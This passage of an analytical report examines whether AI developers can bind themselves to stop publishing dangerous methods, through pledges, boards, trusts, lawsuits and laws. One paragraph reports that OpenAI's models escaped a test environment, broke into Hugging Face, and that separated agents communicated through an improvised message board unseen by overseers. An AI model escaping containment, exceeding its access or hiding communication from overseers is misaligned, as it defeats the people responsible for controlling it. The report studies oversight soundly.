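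The model's results depend on someone being able to detect a breach and penalise it, which is the hard part in practice. In the model, the careless developer also bears the harm from a disaster, whereas a dangerous paper mainly harms outsiders, so its publisher has less to fear. Finally, the model's developers copy successful behaviour over many rounds, which is a poor description of a handful of companies that may run the important race only once.

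### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The closest real test concerned training and deploying models rather than publishing papers. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and said it would pause if a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

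The pledge had an exception from the start, in a footnote, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe was likely. From the second version on, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

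On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. It explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and listed others that it would adopt whatever its rivals did. It turned the most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

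In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic set out what it would still do in three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress:

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
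| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

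The appendix also reversed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep strict safeguards unless it had grounds to believe that a rival was lax. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and must delay only if it has strong evidence that it is ahead or that all its rivals are careful. Anthropic admitted in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and in those cases the new policy doesn't require it to delay.

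Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and called this a clarification. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it had added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. Because this describes an attitude, an outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic hadn't strongly considered pausing.

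Two of the four revisions redefined the threshold for a highly capable model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also meet it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

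In a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model. Whether the company must now delay anything under the appendix depends largely on what it believes about its competitors' unreleased models. It said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

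In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered evidence from before 15 July and found it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Figures in the confidential version of Anthropic's report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

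Anthropic kept some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, out of the public version. It said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and similar to the one it gave in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research. But when a developer keeps a promise to withhold research once its systems grow powerful, it can also make it harder for outsiders to check whether they have reached that point.

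### Was a promise broken?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had never thought of it as a way to make one careful developer slow down while others didn't. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and METR's introductory post suggested a clause that would let cautious developers keep going if others rushed ahead. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

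Karnofsky's main complaint was that the old pledge had distorted Anthropic's work. The pledge's next level was generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, potentially for years. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been very damaging, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

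Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would have alarmed anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a developer that stopped alone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

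A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. The employees had told the commenter to hold Anthropic to its thresholds, and had often dismissed people who predicted that the company would revise them. The commenter, who had only an amateur background in computer security, had also warned that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable. The commenter accepted that the policy's text had always allowed changes, but still considered the rewrite "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

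The written policy supports Karnofsky, but the commenter has a good case about what staff led people to believe. The footnote is a weak answer to anyone who took a job or softened a criticism because of those assurances. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had failed to correct a widespread impression that the pledge was binding. They still came to support the rewrite because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment a company won't follow. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

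Whether this was time inconsistency or a response to something Anthropic had learned has to be judged separately for each of its reasons. Anthropic does seem to have learned something about the tests, since it wrote that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it anticipated (Anthropic, 2026). Politics had also changed. Karnofsky pointed out that companies had introduced such policies when the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak.

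The argument about competitors is different because everyone involved had foreseen it. METR discussed it in 2023, and Anthropic wrote an exception for a reckless rival into the first version of its policy. Karnofsky believed in 2023 that security against states was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, but he hoped that companies would eventually "figure something out". By 2026, Anthropic had also already received much of what the pledge could bring it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and governments had drawn on the same principles in new laws. Because Anthropic already had those gains, it had little reason to keep the pledge. This part fits Kydland and Prescott's pattern quite well.

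Anthropic, however, dropped the pledge before it fell due. It said in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals pressed on, had not yet arisen. Strotz would have recognised this as consistent planning, since Anthropic switched to a plan it expected to carry out. Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have taught other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Revising the pledge early gives people more warning, but it doesn't undo what they have already done in reliance on it.

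### Slowing down without a pledge

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Johnson described this as a delay to the model's release, and quoted Amodei as saying that the company had also held back some launches until it could improve its filters against misuse. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors didn't think a short pause would ruin the company, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

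The same announcement suggests roughly how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can manage alone. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long.

Amodei hopes such examples will spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing to lead, Anthropic induces its rivals to race too.

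Recruits would be a less reliable influence on publishing, because many of them want to publish. If they told others why they chose an employer, that could just as easily lead other companies to publish more.

### What carries over to publishing

A developer that pauses development loses part of its lead, but withholding a training method usually protects that lead. Anthropic's argument about competitors is therefore a poor excuse for breaking a promise to stop publishing. A company that stops publishing while its rivals continue gives up the rewards of publishing, but it won't normally fall behind as a result. A better excuse is that rivals have already published the same thing, which outsiders can at least check.

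The pressure on risk assessment carries over more directly. If calling a method dangerous meant that researchers lost a paper and their company lost the credit, the people judging the method would have reasons to call it harmless. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Anthropic could restore its pledge to pause tomorrow. A developer that loosened a promise to withhold could restore that too, but any method it had published in the meantime would stay public.

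OpenAI's policy on severe risks from AI, the Preparedness Framework, has a clause about competitors that would suit publishing better than Anthropic's appendix. Under the version updated in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

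The clause's obvious weakness is that one reckless company can lower the standard for everyone. If several developers each decide that their own relaxation adds little risk, the total added risk may still be large. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. But it stays bound until another developer releases a system, and releases are normally public, so OpenAI doesn't need to know what its rivals are doing in private.

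A developer could promise in the same way to withhold a dangerous method until a rival has published an equivalent one. The developer would then not have to keep withholding the method pointlessly when *m* collapses, but it could not publish merely because it suspected a rival was about to. To stop small steps from adding up, the exception could cover only the parts the rival had made public. Someone would still have to judge whether the two methods are equivalent, and a company that wants to publish is badly placed to do so.

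## Can a charter or a board hold a company to the promise?

A company could write its promise to stop publishing into a founding document that managers can't easily change, or let a board that doesn't share the managers' incentives decide when to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have all tried something like this, though mostly to control products and company strategy rather than research papers.

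To make a promise to close credible, an internal device of this sort should pass four tests:

1. It has a clear trigger, meaning an event that outsiders can recognise, such as an evaluator's finding that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. The person or body that decides does not gain from publishing.
3. The decider's power covers papers and code as well as product releases. A committee that could only halt product launches could have done nothing about DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, because DeepMind wasn't launching a product.
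4. The rule is hard to amend. If breaking a promise costs a company 10 but rewriting it costs 1, a company facing a temptation of 4 will rewrite it.

### OpenAI's pledge to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter makes one pledge that is much firmer than its forecast about publishing. OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wanted to avoid a late race without time for safety precautions.

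OpenAI gave up little by making this pledge in 2018, when it was a non-profit with no AI model on sale. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and it would lose much of that value if it stopped competing. OpenAI received any goodwill from the pledge years before it might have to act on it, so the pledge is at least as exposed to time inconsistency as a promise to close.

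The trigger is also open to interpretation. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed, and the rival must get close "before we do". Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. A company that expects to finish first can always conclude that the condition doesn't apply, even if a careful rival is only weeks behind.

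OpenAI said in 2018 that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI, but Altman left the pledge out of "Our principles", the statement he published in April 2026. Its closest equivalent there is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under "Adaptability", Altman wrote that OpenAI must "be prepared to update our positions as we learn more". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* read this as explicitly reserving the right to change course.

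Altman didn't mention the Charter, let alone say that the new principles replaced it. When Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the pledge in it, though OpenAI had given little indication of how it now regarded the pledge. So the pledge is still officially in force, but Altman's newer principles omit it.

The Charter has more legal support now than it had in 2018. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions for not objecting. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the Charter. The Delaware version is a little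 stronger. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company is to carry out its mission "using the principles" in the Charter.

It is less clear how hard the Charter is to amend. Under the California terms, OpenAI needs the non-profit's written approval to change its formal mission or its corporate governance guidelines, and the non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of mission. Neither requirement mentions the Charter. An attorney general could argue that deleting an important clause would break the agreement, but OpenAI could reply that it had agreed only to publish the current version of its Charter.

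OpenAI has already reworded one official description of its purpose without attracting much notice. A scholar of non-profits, writing in Claims Journal, found that OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omitted both "safely" and the clause about financial return. The scholar saw this as a sign that profit now came first. That may read too much into the change, because the new wording closely matches the mission OpenAI had already stated in its 2018 Charter. Still, the change shows how easily such a text can be edited.

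None of this does much to hold OpenAI to publishing less. If a court enforced every word of the Charter, OpenAI would have to keep its pledge to stop competing, but it would not have to publish less, because the Charter uses only the word "expect" for that.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is to enforce a founding promise, even for a co-founder who put in $38 million. Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, saying they had betrayed a shared plan to keep OpenAI a non-profit working for the good of humanity. OpenAI's original purpose also included making its findings public, and the two sides had argued for years about whether "open" meant open-source. Anyone trying to enforce a promise to stop publishing would face many of the same obstacles, even though Musk's case concerned roughly the opposite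 promise, to stay open and non-profit.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. The verdict form covered only timing, so the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise (The Decoder, 2026).

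Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He may struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal will almost certainly depend on a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. It also concludes, more broadly, that private individuals are an unreliable means of enforcing a non-profit's promises.

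OpenAI changed gradually, which made it hard to say when the three-year limit for suing began to run. A promise that "safety concerns will reduce our publishing" would have the same weakness, since no single paper would clearly break it. A promise to withhold a specified kind of method would be easier to litigate, because the breach would have a date. The two sides in *Musk v. Altman* also disagreed about whether anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever, and they had to argue from emails and memories about ten years old. The remedies Musk wanted, including $150 billion for charity and the unwinding of OpenAI's for-profit structure, would do little about a dangerous paper that people had already read.

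Most people could not bring such a case. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In a public benefit corporation, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit and public benefit properly. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's May valuation, 2% was about $17 billion. A listing would let many more people sue, but few investors would go to court to make a company publish less when secrecy protects their investment.

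### Why give the decision to someone more cautious?

If a company's leaders will later want to break its promise, they can hand the decision to someone who won't. The economist Kenneth Rogoff worked out this idea for central banks in 1985. A government tempted to create surprise inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Expected and actual inflation are then both lower. But such a banker will also do too little when a shock such as a jump in oil prices threatens jobs. Rogoff concluded that the banker should care more about inflation than the public does, but should still give some weight to employment.

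The same trade-off appears in the base case of the model, where publishing is worth 7 more to the developer than secrecy, withholding prevents harm of 30, and the temptation to publish is 4. Suppose that a committee values the company's gains in the same way but gives harm a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1. For the committee, publishing is worth 7 − 9 = −2, and it withholds the method. Now take a much milder method, where withholding prevents harm of only 5:

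| Weight on harm | Severe method (prevents harm of 30) | Mild method (prevents harm of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the company) | 4, publishes | 6.5, publishes |
| 0.3 (a more cautious committee) | −2, withholds | 5.5, publishes |
| 2 (a committee that counts harm double) | −53, withholds | −3, withholds |

The last committee blocks the mild method even though the company's gain of 7 exceeds the harm of 5. Rogoff's banker had to be more cautious than the public, but here the company gives harm much less weight than the public would, so the committee would need only people with fairly ordinary concern for others, not zealots.

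Delegation works only if the company can't easily replace or bypass the delegate. A government that could dismiss its central banker whenever inflation became tempting would gain little by appointing one. The company must also show the delegate what it plans to publish.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit formally controlled the whole enterprise, and its board could dismiss the chief executive. The board fired Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats when he returned.

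That board controlled everything OpenAI did, so it could have blocked any paper. But the episode is better evidence about firing a popular chief executive than about blocking a paper. Staff whose jobs and shares depended on Altman had a strong common reason to fight the board, while a decision to withhold one training method would mainly upset the people who developed it.

The most relevant body today is the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board. Under the California terms, it oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the non-profit and the company is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist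 Zico Kolter, sits only on the non-profit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.

The non-profit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though the California Attorney General did not describe that power as "sole". On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If they obey this rule, they have no commercial reason to publish, but they also have no commercial reason for secrecy, which in some cases would have kept a dangerous method unpublished. In those cases, they would have to withhold the method because of the harm it could do.

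Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, without pushback, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI hasn't said when or why the committee asked for these delays, or how long they lasted.

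It is also unclear how much the committee is told. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been communicating through an improvised message board since May. A team at OpenAI noticed this at the time but missed its significance. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

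The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the non-profit had given it any staff of its own. Everyone on the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the non-profit. The two people it appointed in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the non-profit's committee can halt the company's products.

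The published terms do not mention papers or code. A broad reading might still cover them, because publishing instructions for building a dangerous system is surely a safety and security issue in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it defines "safety and security issue", and the contract that sets out the committee's approval right is not public. Even on the broad reading, the published terms don't require researchers to send the committee a paper before posting it.

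### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders did not think that was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock to a trust, whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of its directors.

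The trustees come closer to Rogoff's banker than anyone at OpenAI does. They hold no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. One of them, Ben Bernanke, led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Existing trustees choose new ones, although Anthropic says they consult the company.

But the trust isn't completely separate from the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down later that year to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he did anything improper as a trustee. But if trustees can expect good jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on friendly terms with its managers. A rule against hiring former trustees for a few years would remove that reason.

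The Trust acts mainly by choosing directors, and Anthropic does not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust is also entitled to notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice requirement might cover giving away a model's weights, but it would hardly cover a paper about how Anthropic trained the model. To stop a paper, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and Anthropic would probably have published it by then.

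The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Its appointees became a majority of the board in 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trustees had still not filled his seat by early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. Anthropic's chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie. So for at least four months, the Trust's directors, who were meant to be the majority, could lose any vote that split along those lines.

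In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the Trust did not prevent this either. The trustees may have agreed with the change, but either way the Trust gave the pledge little protection.

Anthropic changed the balance again as it prepared to go public. Under the structure it set out that October, its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and can elect three directors, while the Trust elects four. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a new check on the Trust. When the trustees fill one designated seat of their four, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote.

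An employee vote could protect the company from a reckless trust, but it could also weaken a promise to stop publishing. If the trustees chose a director to block dangerous papers, the researchers who wrote those papers would be among the voters. The Trust's majority is four to three, so losing even one seat would end it.

The Trust's powers can also be changed. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it called it an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, outside investors can no longer reach a supermajority without them. That protects the Trust from impatient shareholders, but it also makes the Trust's survival depend partly on the people it is supposed to check. The exact thresholds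 are in a trust agreement that was still not public in early October, and loops urged Anthropic to publish it.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports a similar complaint from outside experts about Anthropic's wider promises, which is that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Withholding a training method usually costs shareholders little, so a promise to stop publishing might go untested for years.

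### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind tried to get an independent structure after it had sold itself to Google. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards separating the two. According to a biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby, which Axios summarised, lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go, but Google kept it.

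The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted the company and they could refuse. Afterwards Google owned the laboratory and had little reason to give up control. A developer that wants an independent board to restrain it later should therefore set one up before it takes the money. Anthropic partly did this in 2021, when it wrote an early version of its Trust into its first investment documents.

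It is hard to know whether an independent DeepMind would have published less. Without Google's money, it might have had to commercialise its research sooner, which could have made it more secretive about methods and less careful about products. Or it might have kept more of its academic culture and published more.

DeepMind's internal ethics board is the only one of these bodies known to have discussed a capabilities paper, the one on Chinchilla, but it had no visible independence from the company.

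The four tests give quite different results for the different devices:

| Device | Clear trigger | Decider who does not gain from publishing | Power over papers and code | Hard to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, on publishing | No | No, OpenAI decides | Concerns papers, but only as a forecast | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No fixed trigger, but it can act below the risk thresholds | Partly, since only its chair is off the company's board | Not mentioned | Fairly hard, as the attorney general must get advance notice |
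| Anthropic's Trust | No | Yes for trustees, but directors make the decisions | Only indirectly, by choosing directors | Fairly hard, though stockholders can override trustees |
| DeepMind's internal ethics board | None made public | No | Discussed at least one paper | No known obstacle |

### Can investors and staff overrule a board?

Many people concluded from Altman's return in 2023 that a board's legal powers mean little when investors and staff oppose it. Directors can't make researchers stay or investors keep paying. Investors can also change the board's powers in advance. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit business. Those terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to replace its old structure, so Altman did not have to break any rule to weaken it.

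The attorneys general then limited what OpenAI could do. OpenAI had first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, but it left the non-profit in control after they intervened. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured the rule that directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's consent, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The directors had no comparable outside support in 2023.

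These changes make it harder to remove a safeguard quietly. They do much less about the pressure that defeated the board in 2023, because staff can still leave and investors can still withhold money. The attorney general's right to 21 days' notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. The non-profit's control depends on its special shares, which its board can give up whenever it chooses, and nearly all the people who would decide this also help run the company.

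The objection is weaker for limits on publishing than for most other board decisions. Investors lose money when a board delays a product or fires a successful chief executive, but they often gain when it keeps a training method secret. Staff are more likely than investors to resist, but a committee that blocked only a few especially dangerous papers would probably not face anything like the 2023 revolt.

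The main weakness of OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust as checks on publishing is therefore that neither has a clear mandate to review papers, which is a more basic problem than the risk of being overruled. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily. The non-profit's board defined the committee's authority in a resolution of September 2024, and it could pass another requiring the committee's consent before anyone published training methods for models above a stated danger level. That would still be narrower than the bylaw Altman proposed in 2015. The committee would also need staff who could understand the papers and enough access to notice when a researcher had failed to submit one.

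## Can governments, courts or contracts bind a developer from outside?

A company picks most of its own directors and can usually rewrite its charter, but it has less control over governments, courts and the parties it contracts with. These outsiders can enforce a promise to stop publishing only if breaking it is grounds for a lawsuit or a fine, and most AI laws so far require developers to disclose information rather than withhold it.

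### Pledges made to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine others had signed by July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models before release and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They did not promise to withhold methods, but their record gives some idea of how companies treat a promise to a government when breaking it carries no penalty.

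Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members separately scored every company, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

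OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%). Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces.

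A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, not that the company had broken it. The companies had promised to publish such evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and a company that described its security in full might help thieves. Wang and colleagues still thought companies could disclose more than they did, since at least one company had met each of the indicators on weights.

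The White House set up no way to monitor the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they had done about it and whether they had changed anything as a result. A developer that had promised to withhold dangerous methods could report on its promise without revealing them by publishing how many papers it had reviewed and how many it had blocked, and letting an outsider check the figures against its records.

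### Laws that turn a company's policy into a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalizes developers that ignore their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine.

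New York's RAISE Act, which imposes nearly the same duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Many of them have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

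| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a large developer publish? | Its safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | A summary of its training data |
| Must it follow its own policy? | Yes | Yes | It must manage serious risks in any case, and signatories of the code also commit to a written framework |
| May it change the policy? | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but signatories must inform the AI Office |
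| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a developer to withhold a training method. But a developer could promise to do so in its California framework, as in the earlier hypothetical about biological weapons. Could the attorney general enforce such a promise?

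Governments, courts or contracts might bind a developer, but it would have several ways to escape the obligation. California law defines catastrophic risk in terms of the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and publishing a paper is arguably none of these. The developer could also argue that its clause on papers was never part of the framework that the law requires it to follow.

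A developer could also change the framework first, which would be easier. It could delete the clause, publish the method the next day and post its reasons within the month. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly in 2026, and a company could do the same with its California framework as long as it explained each change. The duty to explain is still useful because it stops a company from silently dropping a promise, as OpenAI more or less did with the Charter's sentence on publishing.

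The fines under SB 53 are also small. A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers. Under the EU Act, a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, which might well change its decision to publish. But that fine applies to breaches of risk-management duties, so a regulator would have to argue that publishing a method breached one of them.

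SB 53 could help more with detection. A developer can't use a contract to stop safety staff from telling the attorney general that it has broken the law, and it can't punish them for doing so. If the promise to stop publishing were clearly part of the developer's framework, a safety researcher who saw a manager approve a forbidden paper could report it under this protection. The law protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a colleague who trains models might not be covered.

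The AI Office could also become a good checker. It can ask for documentation of a model's training methods, including those the developer has never published. An official who had read the documentation could recognise one of those methods if it later appeared in a paper.

A law can also lose its force before a developer has to obey it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators cut both figures by 90% before the law took effect, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that relies on a statute to hold it to its commitments therefore depends on legislators, whose plans can also be time-inconsistent. Also that December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national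 standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Can a government forbid publication?

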